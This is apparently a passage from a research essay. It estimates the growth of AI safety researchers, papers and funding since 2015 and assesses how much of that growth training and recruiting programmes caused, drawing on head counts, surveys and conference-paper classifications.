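Sempere explains the early advice by arguing that a movement should keep adding money to recruiting until the return falls to what the money would earn elsewhere. If recruiting returns 10% a year at first and investments return 6%, the movement should expand recruiting until it also returns about 6%. The amount this takes doesn't depend on how rich the movement is. A poor movement that can't borrow should therefore begin by spending nearly everything on recruiting, while a rich one can spend the full amount at once and have money left for other things.

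The 2020 simulations started from a rich movement, with $10 billion and 100,000 members, and the early advice was completely different. Nearly all members should begin by earning money, because the simulations assumed that investments return 6% a year while wages grow by only 3%, which makes money earned early worth more. What a movement should do first therefore depends on whether it is short of money or people, which can't be determined from a single growth rate.

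The advice for the later years changed between versions. In the March 2021 draft, almost all members who do direct work or recruit end up in one of those two activities. In the November 2021 summary, the shares of members in each activity settle at constant levels, but almost all the spending ends up going to one activity. Which one depends on where money substitutes better for people. Earning to give eventually disappears in the November version because a movement with plenty of capital does better to hire.

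The numbers are just as uncertain. The 2020 draft reports that recruiters settle at about 0.5% of the movement, but solving its equations with its example values gives a long-run share of about 22%, so the simulation probably has an error.

In the November version, a patient movement also stops growing. This is because of "brutal" diminishing returns to recruiting, according to a reply from the model's side in the comments on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. If a movement loses 5% of its members a year and can never recruit more than 500 a year, however much it spends, it can't grow past 10,000 people. If extra money always brings in more recruits, there is no such ceiling, and recruiting becomes more attractive. The reply says that only empirical work can settle which case is realistic.

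For AI safety, the late advice probably never becomes relevant. It applies only to a movement whose discount rate is below r − ye, where r is the return on money, y is the growth of labour productivity and e is again the curvature. With a 6% return, 2% productivity growth and logarithmic returns, the limit is 4% a year. Ord's estimate for the next five years already implies a discount rate of 4.4% a year, if savings are useless once transformative AI arrives. One commenter added that movements also lose money when donors leave or charities change their aims. The respondent agreed that this lowers the return on saving, and so makes a movement more likely to count as impatient.

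Sempere notes that the model also doesn't let the movement reduce existential risk, or let research make later work more efficient. Good direct work doesn't attract members in the model either, although readers asked for that link. One commenter suggested counting such work as recruiting, in which case the early rule still holds. That rule, the most useful part of the model for AI safety, is to compare the return on the next recruiting project, not the average one, with the return on everything else the money could do before the deadline.

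## How fast the field has grown since 2015

Technical AI safety research employed between 11 and 24 times as many people in 2025 as in 2015, or 27–37% growth a year. The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Most of the models discussed so far assume slower growth than either. But all such figures depend on whom and what researchers decide to count, and a different decision can change the growth rate by 10 or 20 percentage points.

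### Two head counts, three years apart

The most detailed head counts are in Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and his update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In both, he listed organisations and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each devotes to safety, so two people working half time count as one. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes subjects such as self-driving cars and biased algorithms.

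| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 86 | 500 | 80% |
| Total | 363 | 1,104 | 45% |

McAleese rounds his counts of technical and non-technical FTEs to 300 and 100 for 2022, and to 600 and 500 for 2025. The rounding lowers the annual technical growth rate from 30% to 26%. His first version of the 2025 count had 620 technical FTEs, but a reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice. He merged the two entries, which reduced the count to 604.

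The 2022 figures are also uncertain. McAleese gave a range for each organisation, and the low ends of the technical ranges add up to 99 people and the high ends to 558. Adding them exaggerates the uncertainty, because he is unlikely to have erred in the same direction every time. Still, the largest entry was an estimate of 80 people labelled "other", with a range of 15 to 150.

A bigger problem is that the second list is more thorough than the first. Sixteen technical groups are named on both lists and were still active in 2025. Together they grew from 164 FTEs to 215, only 9% a year. About 240 of the remaining FTEs were at groups that started in 2023 or later. The other 150 or so were at groups that existed by 2022 but weren't named on the earlier technical list.

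If all of those 150 were already doing safety work in 2022, and none of them were among the 80 "others", growth between the two counts was about 12% a year. But the "others" included independent researchers and PhD students, and the 2025 list has almost nobody outside a group. Leaving the "others" out of the 2022 total raises the estimate to 45%. So 30% is a sensible middle estimate, but the true rate could be much lower or higher.

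Combining different people's counts gives even less reliable results. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 100 technical researchers in 2022, roughly a third of McAleese's figure of 277. A Vox article estimated about 50 in 2020. Growth from Vox's figure to McAleese's would be 135% a year, but most of that probably comes from switching sources. Todd's own estimates, 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, imply 27% a year.

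### How the yearly curve hides hiring

McAleese also estimated the field's size in each year from 2010 to 2025. His exponential fits give growth of 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for technical organisations. The often-quoted 21% is probably too low because of how he reconstructed the earlier years.

The 2025 curve counts every organisation at its present size from the day it started, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 said that at most 30 people were then doing what he would call research on existential risk from AI, well below the 50 or so on the curve. McAleese agreed that his own figure for 2015 was too high. He suggested that assuming each organisation started with one person and grew linearly might be more realistic, though this would be wrong for groups that grow quickly and then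 level off.

Below, we apply that suggestion to his corrected table. The second column keeps his assumption that organisations have always been their present size. In the third, each organisation starts with one person and adds staff at a steady rate until 2025 or until it closes.

| Year | Technical FTEs, present sizes projected back | Technical FTEs, steady growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
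| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

If we assume that organisations have always been their present size, the field grew by 22% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 31% a year from 2020 to 2025. If we assume that they grew steadily, the rates are 26% and 50%. The third column also fits the reader's memory of 2015 better. For 2022, McAleese counted 197 people at named organisations, which is closer to the third column than to the second, although his list of organisations was shorter then.

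Both versions show growth speeding up after 2020, and the second half of the decade is the better guide for anyone deciding what to do now. The actual rate for 2020–2025 was probably between 31% and 50%. One reason to lean towards the lower end is that McAleese's 2025 table includes only three organisations that had closed and omits Encultured AI, which had two people on the 2022 list. If it omits other defunct groups too, the early totals are too low and the growth rates too high.

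The method also affects how recent years look. One reader thought the curve was starting to flatten like an S-curve, which would be important if it meant the field was nearing a ceiling. McAleese replied that he was writing in September, so he had not yet captured all the organisations that would start in 2025. The curve also flattens because the method counts each group at its current size from the year it started, so the curve rises only when a new group starts. If Anthropic had doubled its safety staff in 2025, the extra people would be counted from 2021. We therefore can't use the curve to judge whether growth is slowing.

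McAleese's 2022 model assumed that organisations grew linearly from zero, and it gave a growth rate of 28% a year. The change of method probably explains some of the fall to 21% in his later analysis. The 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 604. Most of the error arose because his fitted curve had only about 230 people in 2022, although he had counted 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have led to 581.

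His forecast for the number of organisations was less accurate. He listed about 20 in 2022, when the number was growing at 14% a year, and expected 40 by 2029. By 2025 he listed 67 active organisations. Some of the difference comes from a more thorough search, but many of the additions were new organisations, including Goodfire and Transluce, which together had 44 FTEs.

The same table gives a rough total for the work done so far, which is what matters if returns are logarithmic. From 2015 to 2024, technical researchers did about 2,500 researcher-years of work if organisations were always their present size, or about 1,200 if they grew steadily. In either case, about half of that work was done in the last two years. One more year at the 2025 staffing level would add between a quarter and a half of the previous ten years' total.

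### People the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected in a comment on the EA Forum version of the 2025 analysis that it counts only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research, some of them full time, without belonging to such an organisation or using the label. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, where the table has 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table.

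McAleese estimated the size of the field by counting staff at safety organisations, which he acknowledged is a proxy. He found the organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For large companies, he used published research agendas and output to count teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He acknowledged that this leaves out people who divide their time between safety and other research.

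One critic tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 analysis estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 analysis estimated more than 100. The critic argued that if each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the latest count is probably 50–100% too low as well, which would mean roughly 900–1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese answered that the change in method had also raised the early figures. Projecting present sizes back to earlier years accounts for much of the revision, so the argument is weaker evidence of an undercount than it first appears.

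Leaving people out of a head count distorts the growth rate only if the share left out changes over time. A count that always includes half the field still shows the right percentage growth. But judging by who publishes the papers, universities probably added safety researchers faster than the dedicated organisations did, so the head counts are more likely to understate growth than overstate it.

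The companies building AI were growing at least as fast. Another reader estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) was rising by 30–40% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If those estimates are right, safety researchers grew quickly in number but did not become a clearly larger share of AI researchers.

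### Governance staff

The rise from 86 to 500 non-technical FTEs is a much poorer guide to growth, because the 2025 list is looser than the 2022 one. McAleese tightened the 2022 figures after a reader argued that several institutes did little work on existential risk and that 55 was a better total. The 2025 list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 FTEs, up from 4. A member of its staff commented that the centre covers many topics in ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the governance of very capable AI.

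Of the FTEs in the 2025 count, 128 are at groups that existed by 2022 but weren't on the earlier non-technical list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute with 15 each. Another 195 are at organisations that started in 2023 or later. This part of the increase is easier to believe, and much of it is in government. The European AI Office has 50 FTEs in the table, and the UK's AI Security Institute has 25 besides its 50 technical staff.

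McAleese found that a straight line fits the non-technical data well, and described growth as about 30% a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate falls as the field gets larger, and the 30% figure can only be an average. Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but many academics may have added the tag without changing what they work on.

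### Trainees in 2026

A spring 2026 review of the talent pipeline projected that technical research fellowships would produce 2,000–2,500 graduates that year, three to four times the number of technical FTEs McAleese had counted a few months earlier.

If most of those graduates moved into full-time safety jobs, the field would more than double within a year. The earlier head counts give no evidence that it can absorb people that quickly. Some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to a degree or a research job outside safety, and many may do safety work where the head counts miss it. A model that uses graduate numbers to estimate growth in researchers therefore also needs an estimate of how many graduates find safety work and stay.

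### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Papers are easier to count than people. In 2026 a small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest general machine learning conferences. The model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

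| Year | Safety papers | Change on previous year | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | – | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | +189% | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | +19% | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | +55% | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | +110% | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | +266% | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | +101% | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | – | 8.3% | 11,979 |

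From 2019 to 2025, safety papers increased by 109% a year and all accepted papers by 29%. The count in *Whose Safety?* grew at a similar rate. Safety papers' share of all accepted papers, which removes the effect of conference growth, grew by 62% a year.

The 109% figure depends heavily on the count of nine papers in 2019. If the classifier missed another nine that year, growth would be 86%. Such an error is plausible because the team wrote the classifier's instructions in 2026, and older papers may describe similar problems in different words. Growth was also very uneven. The number of safety papers rose by 266% between 2023 and 2024 alone, after large language models gave researchers many new systems to attack, defend and study.

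The team acknowledges that the boundaries of the safety class are fuzzy, especially where safety overlaps with factual accuracy, explainability and fairness. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. The next three are training models to follow human intentions, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Together, these four topics account for 73% of the total. Many papers on these topics would be useful even to a company that never thought about catastrophic risk, and the team did not score how much each paper reduces that risk.

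By contrast, the classifier found only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try to, and 27 on the theory of how agents reason. Much of this work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which the count excludes. An earlier analysis of preprints and of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site, found fewer than 20 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. The total grew by over 80% a year, and posts increased faster than preprints.

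Papers have therefore multiplied much faster than staff at safety organisations, partly because other researchers wrote most of the new papers. The team searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The number of papers with such a link grew by 63% a year, and the number without one by 113%. Even 63% is faster than the growth in staff, perhaps because researchers now submit work to conferences that they would once have posted online, or because more of them co-write papers with academics.

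The number of papers has probably grown faster than the total amount of work. Another project used the AI model Claude to assemble a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers published since 2020, and its creator thought most of them weren't substantive, though that is only one person's impression.

### A broader definition

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts a much larger body of research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, with growth of 312% over that period, or 33% a year. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found almost the same rate. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that the earlier edition showed an increase from around 1,800 articles a year in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022.

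For comparison, the three-conference classification found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO covers far more journals and conferences, and its deliberately broad definition includes research on making AI systems do what they are supposed to do in real use without harmful side effects. Bias, explanations of credit decisions and the testing of self-driving cars all count, but public policy usually doesn't. Staff at Georgetown labelled sample articles by hand. ETO then used keywords and similar rules to label a larger set automatically, and trained a classifier on that set. It describes the resulting numbers as estimates.

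Even with this growth, safety made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research was growing too. The contrast with the conference figures suggests that work on advanced AI grew from almost nothing while older subjects, such as robustness and bias, grew more slowly. A model of catastrophic AI risk needs a narrower definition of safety than ETO's, but the 33% figure is a useful check on the claim that everything called safety doubles each year.

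Growth also varied greatly between countries. In its later data, ETO reports that articles with American authors rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024 (11% a year), those with British authors by 119% (17% a year), and those with Chinese authors by 365% (36% a year). These counts include only articles in English. Head counts that cover mostly British and American organisations may miss some of the fastest growth, though much of that growth may be in topics that have little to do with existential risk.

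ETO's editions are too inconsistent to combine into one long series. Thirty percent of the 45,000 articles in the earlier edition, or about 13,500, had American authors. The later edition includes only 11,829 American articles, even though it covers a period one year later, when American output was higher. ETO has probably changed its underlying data or its classifier, so a growth rate calculated from the first year of one edition and the last year of another could be badly wrong.

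### Money

There is no consistent series for total spending on AI safety since 2015, but Open Philanthropy's records cover much of the period. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made its first grant in the area in August 2015. Cook and Corlouer put its total up to 2022 at $243.5 million, an average of about $34 million a year. The linear trend in its yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021 is a rise of about $9 million a year after inflation, with large swings around it. An overview quoted by Longterm Wiki puts the funder's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million.

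Spending then rose sharply. According to a 2026 list of AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving donated $400 million in 2025, almost nine times the 2023 figure. The two figures come from different compilers, who may have defined AI safety differently, so the implied tripling each year is very rough. Coefficient Giving expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Together, it and three other funders on the list (Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic) expected to increase their giving from $490 million in 2025 to $1.7 billion in 2026. These 2026 figures are plans, and funders often have money available before they find enough good projects to spend it on.

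Grant funding can also grow at a different rate from the number of people in the field. A grant made in 2025 may pay for staff who start in 2026 or 2027, so funding can rise before hiring does. Grants can pay for computing power and higher salaries without adding anyone. Grant totals also leave out safety researchers whom AI companies and governments employ directly.

Cook and Corlouer had to guess how quickly earlier spending grew in order to estimate how much research and influence already existed in 2022. They assumed growth of 25% a year since 2005 for research and 40% a year since 2015 for influence, and that Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the total. These assumptions imply that Open Philanthropy was spending roughly $60 million a year by 2022, which looks a little high next to its $46 million in 2023. Extending the same growth rates to 2025 would have produced a much larger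 error.

### Assumed and observed growth

The table compares the models' growth rates with the closest available measurement. The figures for technical staff are ranges because the two ways of reconstructing earlier years give different results.

| Model input | Assumed growth per year | Closest measurement | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total work implied by Cotton-Barratt's respondents | 4% (range −12% to 8%) over 45 years | Technical staff, 2015–2025: 27–37% | Far too low for the first decade |
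| Forethought's figure for the effective altruism community | 10–25% | Technical staff, 2015–2025: 27–37% | Too low if applied to AI safety |
| Ord's hundredfold return over 30 years | 17%, all self-driven | Technical staff, 2015–2025: 27–37%, from all causes | Not comparable until we know the cause |
| The same return over the 12 years to 2038 | 47%, all self-driven | Technical staff, 2020–2025: 31–50%, from all causes | Probably too high |
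| Cook and Corlouer's stock of people, skills and trust | 40%, falling towards 20% | Technical staff, 2020–2025: 31–50% | About right for people; nobody has measured the rest |
| Cook and Corlouer's money | 20%, falling to 8.5% | Effective altruism's wealth, 2015–2022, without Bankman-Fried: 6–7% | Too high at first |
| McAleese's 2022 forecast of technical researchers | 28% | Difference between his counts, 2022–2025: 30% | About right |

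Cook and Corlouer's assumed growth rate for money applies to money that donors have not yet spent, so the recent surge in grants doesn't test it. A donor can double its grants while its fortune shrinks, and grants have risen partly because donors chose to spend faster, as Cook and Corlouer advised.

The largest error is in the first row. At 4% a year, the field would have been about one and a half times as large in 2025 as in 2015, but it was at least ten times as large. The respondents' estimate of total work could still turn out right if growth stops soon. In the earlier illustration, the soon deadline is 2025 and the later one is 2060. If technical staff stayed at 604 from 2025 to 2060, the total work done by 2060 would be about ten times the total by 2025, which matches the respondents' median. Any growth after 2025 would raise the ratio, and with outside growth, a higher ratio favours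 work aimed at the earlier deadline.

The worked comparison between a year of research and a year of field-building assumed growth of 22% a year (a continuous rate of 20%). With outside growth, raising the rate to 27% a year lowers the score for field-building from 0.74 to 0.68, and raising it to 50% lowers the score to 0.61, so research remains the better choice. With self-driven growth, the score rises from 2.06 to 2.13 at 27% and 2.36 at 50%, so field-building remains better. These calculations extend the measured rates for 20 years, which is unrealistic because even 27% a year would turn 604 people into about 72,000.

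## How much of the growth field-building caused

In the worked comparison between a year of research and a year of recruiting, which assumed the field grows 20% a year, recruiting was the better choice only if the field's own efforts brought in more than about 44% of newcomers. The field has grown somewhat faster than 20% a year since 2015, so the advice depends heavily on how many newcomers would have come anyway.

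Nobody has measured how much of the field's growth was caused by field-building. Many people in the field credit recruiting and training programmes for their careers, but most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible link to those programmes or their funders.

### The field without the programmes

Suppose a field grows from S people to N. Without field-building, only M people would have been doing comparable work by the deadline. Field-building then caused this share of the growth:

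(N − M) / (N − S)

McAleese counted 363 FTEs in 2022 and 1,104 in 2025. If the 2025 total would have been 800 without any programmes, the programmes caused 304 of the 741 added FTEs, or 41%. The total without programmes has to include people who would have done similar work under another name, such as an academic who studies the same flaws in AI models but doesn't call it safety.

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that placing a graduate in a job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise the programme has "moved a person around rather than adding one". The condition about the employer is slightly too strict, because the field still gains a person if the runner-up, whom the employer would otherwise have hired, finds another safety job instead of leaving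 the field.

Some programmes mainly bring people into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the area eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that meeting people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety sped her up by about six months. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's post that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible.

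Whether a programme brings in people who would never have joined the field or only gets people to join sooner matters a lot when the deadline is far away. Suppose a programme trains 100 people ten years before the deadline, and they start work immediately. If half of them would never have joined without it, the programme adds 500 researcher-years. If all would have joined six months later without it, it adds 50. With two years left, the figures are 100 and 50.

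### What people in the field credit

The best-known evidence for self-driven growth comes from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. In 2023 its staff asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were the most common (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

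80,000 Hours gives the result as "over 60%" of several hundred people in AI safety. But the respondents worked, or were likely to work, on global catastrophic risks in general, so some may have had little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving also found some of them through field-building organisations, and the respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking. Bergal discloses these problems and says her team tries to correct for them when it uses the data.

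The 60% is the share of people who named at least one funded programme among four influences, so such programmes could make up as little as 15% of all the influences listed. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences together accounted for 186 of at most 1,316 influences listed, or at least 14%.

A harder problem is that nearly everyone Coefficient Giving asked had already joined the field or was in the process of joining. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey, describes it in *Introduction & Takeaways* as "primarily data about success stories". Suppose 100 people are certain to join a field, and 60 of them take a popular course first. All 60 might list the course as an important influence, even though it added nobody to the field.

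We also can't work out a programme's effect by counting the people who name it as an influence. Kidd lists seven influences on his career, including a university group, a book, a workshop and MATS. If he needed all seven, removing any one would have kept him out of the field. If any one was enough, removing a single programme would have changed nothing, but removing every programme might have kept him out. The effects of individual programmes therefore don't add up to the effect of field-building as a whole.

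For the 2020 survey, the funder (then called Open Philanthropy) invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers considered especially valuable, and 217 answered, according to the survey's methodology post on the EA Forum. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to brainstorm what had increased their positive impact beyond that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, without worrying yet about whether something else would have had the same effect. Respondents then chose their top four factors.

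About 45–50% of the 867 listed factors clearly related to effective altruism and neighbouring communities. The rest included factors such as a supportive family or an open mind. Prompting also made a large difference. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when people answered questions about a list of organisations and writings, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. The 60% figure from 2023 comes from unprompted answers, so this problem should affect it less.

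The surveys could also understate how much growth the field generated. In 2020, about 30% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign to a named person, organisation, work or group went to individual people. Many of them may have been in the field because of earlier programmes. In 2023, 37 respondents named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk. In the growth models, the influence of his writing counts as self-driven growth, though it can't be credited to any training programme.

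These answers make it hard to believe that field-building did almost nothing for the specialist community before 2023, but they are a poor guide to later growth. The 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and two-thirds of the FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count were added after his 2022 count. Bergal also says that people used to enter the field through effective altruism much more often, and now commonly encounter AI safety directly.

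80,000 Hours doesn't think the field would have grown nearly as much over the whole period without active field-building. Its staff have advised many people on these careers, so their opinion has some weight. But 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation, and it discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

Its example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, shows how much estimates of field-building's effect depend on guesswork. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people 10 percentage points more likely to join, they account for nearly 100 careers. That would be 13% of the 741 FTEs the field gained between 2022 and 2025, by McAleese's counts. At 33 points, BlueDot alone would reach the 44% threshold,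 and at 50 points its share would be 67%.

This comparison is very rough. The periods differ, and 1,000 alumni would be almost everyone in McAleese's 2025 count, so the two sources probably define an AI safety job differently. But no published study rules out either 10 or 50.

### Training programmes without comparison groups

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own judgements. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Her audit prompted ML4Good, another training programme, to publish an impact assessment with a response rate and full costs, but it had no comparison group either.

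MATS publishes more data on its alumni than most programs do. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who responded, fewer than half of the total, were working on AI alignment or control, or researching alignment independently. Kidd also cites a finding that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean almost any probability.

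Thomas-Walters thinks the most informative figure is that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. This seems right for some, though being willing to work unpaid doesn't get anyone a good mentor. When MATS asked scholars in its 2023–24 winter programme what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So the programme probably took some people who were already in the field and some who weren't.

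In a later survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. New skills can increase the amount of useful research even if the number of jobs is fixed, but a better résumé or reference may just help one candidate beat another, unless the employer would otherwise have left the post empty.

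AI Safety Camp was the only programme in the audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessment, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, discloses that Yagudin is a former participant. Thomas-Walters quotes its warning that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so those who become much more active afterwards may have done so without it.

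Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them. A funder has a good reason to find out whether its grants are working, but it also chose those grants, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if they could check the methods.

### Papers from outside the field's organisations

The strongest evidence for outside growth comes from safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. In 2019, 5 of 9 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers without a link made up 800 of the 945-paper increase, or 85%.

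Nine papers are too few to estimate the linked share in 2019, but this hardly affects the 85%, which would only have risen to 85.1% if all nine had been linked. The fall in the linked share doesn't depend on 2019 either. The team that classified the papers found links in about 600 of them across all years. If it counted consistently, roughly a third of the papers from 2020 to 2025 had a link, compared with 16% in 2026. The team thinks it missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change these conclusions.

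However, a paper can have a link even if field-building didn't cause it, and field-building can cause papers that have no link. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and some of those academics would have done similar research with other money. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as safety organisations here, so papers that exist because a company hired more researchers may count as linked.

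In the other direction, a professor may take up interpretability after reading a paper from a safety group, or because a student has taken a BlueDot course. Neither influence would appear in the acknowledgements of the professor's papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was partly an attempt to draw in such researchers. If it worked, much of the growth attributed to outsiders began with the field's own work.

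The outside papers may also do less to reduce catastrophic risk, which the classification didn't measure. In 2026 there were 804 papers without a link and 150 with one, so the two groups contribute equally if the average outside paper is about a fifth as useful as the average linked one. If it is less useful than that, the field's own organisations still do most of the relevant work at these conferences.

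### Language models, governments and companies

The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. Recruiting usually builds up more gradually, so the timing suggests a cause other than field-building. But training programmes were expanding in the same years, and they probably found recruits more easily because AI was in the news.

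When two causes reinforce each other, we can't divide the growth neatly between them. Suppose public interest alone would have brought in 100 people and programmes alone 50, but together they bring in 300. The field would lose 200 people without the programmes and 250 without the public interest, so removing either would eliminate most of the growth. For someone deciding whether to start another programme, the relevant number is how many people it would add given existing public interest.

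Government institutes make up a smaller part of the increase. In McAleese's 2025 count, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office together have 125 FTEs, or 17% of the growth since 2022. Governments created these jobs and would presumably have found someone to fill most of them even without field-building. But people in the field may have helped persuade governments to create the institutes, and may have trained some of the applicants, and a staff count doesn't show how much difference that made.

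Hiring by companies raises a similar problem. Gabriel Wu, whose story Bergal collected, went through Harvard's student safety group, a bootcamp and an internship at Redwood before joining OpenAI's alignment staff. Without these programs, OpenAI might have given the job to an equally able engineer who cared less about catastrophic risk. In that case, field-building changed who does the work, and perhaps which problems they choose, but not the number of researchers.

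How often this happens depends on whether the field is short of people or of jobs. Thomas-Walters cites a review suggesting that the field lacks senior mentors, managers and grantmakers more than junior researchers. 80,000 Hours says some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but usually only a few meet the requirements, and those few tend to get several offers. It gives the example of IAPS, an AI policy group, where one round of a fellowship drew thousands of applications but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. A programme that trains people to run fellowships may therefore add more to the field than one that produces more fellows.

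### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Training programmes already hold some of the data needed to measure their effect. Most score their applicants and reject the majority. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the programme caused it. Thomas-Walters proposes using mostly public profiles to check who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

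This method, called regression discontinuity, is common in research on education. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares barely admitted and barely rejected applicants to public universities in Texas. Those who got in were typically 12 percentage points more likely to ever complete a bachelor's degree, and their earnings were eventually 8% higher. *Breaking Ties*, by Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita, uses lotteries and cut-offs to study New York schools. It finds that top-rated schools help their pupils, but by less than simple comparisons suggest. The bias in those comparisons is especially large for top-rated schools that select their pupils. Fellowships are also very selective, so we should expect their raw placement rates to exaggerate their effects.

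MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. It scored those who passed an initial screen, sent the top 600 or so to mentors, and made about 120 offers. The cut-off at 600 is clear, but most people just above it didn't get a place. If crossing it raises someone's chance of admission by 10 percentage points, and MATS brings 30% of its fellows into the field, the share who enter the field would be only three points higher just above the cut-off than just below it. Comparing the last people whom mentors accepted with the first on their waiting lists would be a better way to estimate MATS's effect, though each mentor ranks only a few applicants.

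Small cohorts make a programme's effect hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of people working on AI safety, a simple comparison needs about 40 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 in each group. ARENA, a technical bootcamp, takes 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs, a research programme, takes 12 to 16, so programmes would have to pool their data.

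Even a large study comparing admitted and rejected applicants could underestimate or overestimate a programme's effect. Many rejected applicants join another programme, as Kidd did when he took part in the MATS pilot after two other organisations turned him down. The comparison would then miss any effect the programmes share. Competition for jobs can make the effect look too large. For example, ten admitted and ten rejected applicants might compete for ten jobs, with eight going to admitted applicants and two to rejected ones. The programme would appear to raise the chance of getting a job by 60 percentage points, even though the field would have ten people with or without it.

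A study of applicants near the cut-off would also exclude the best ones. Someone who works with ML4Good commented that its top three participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. A lottery among all the strong applicants would test this, but Kidd objects that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. A study of past applicants wouldn't require any change to admissions.

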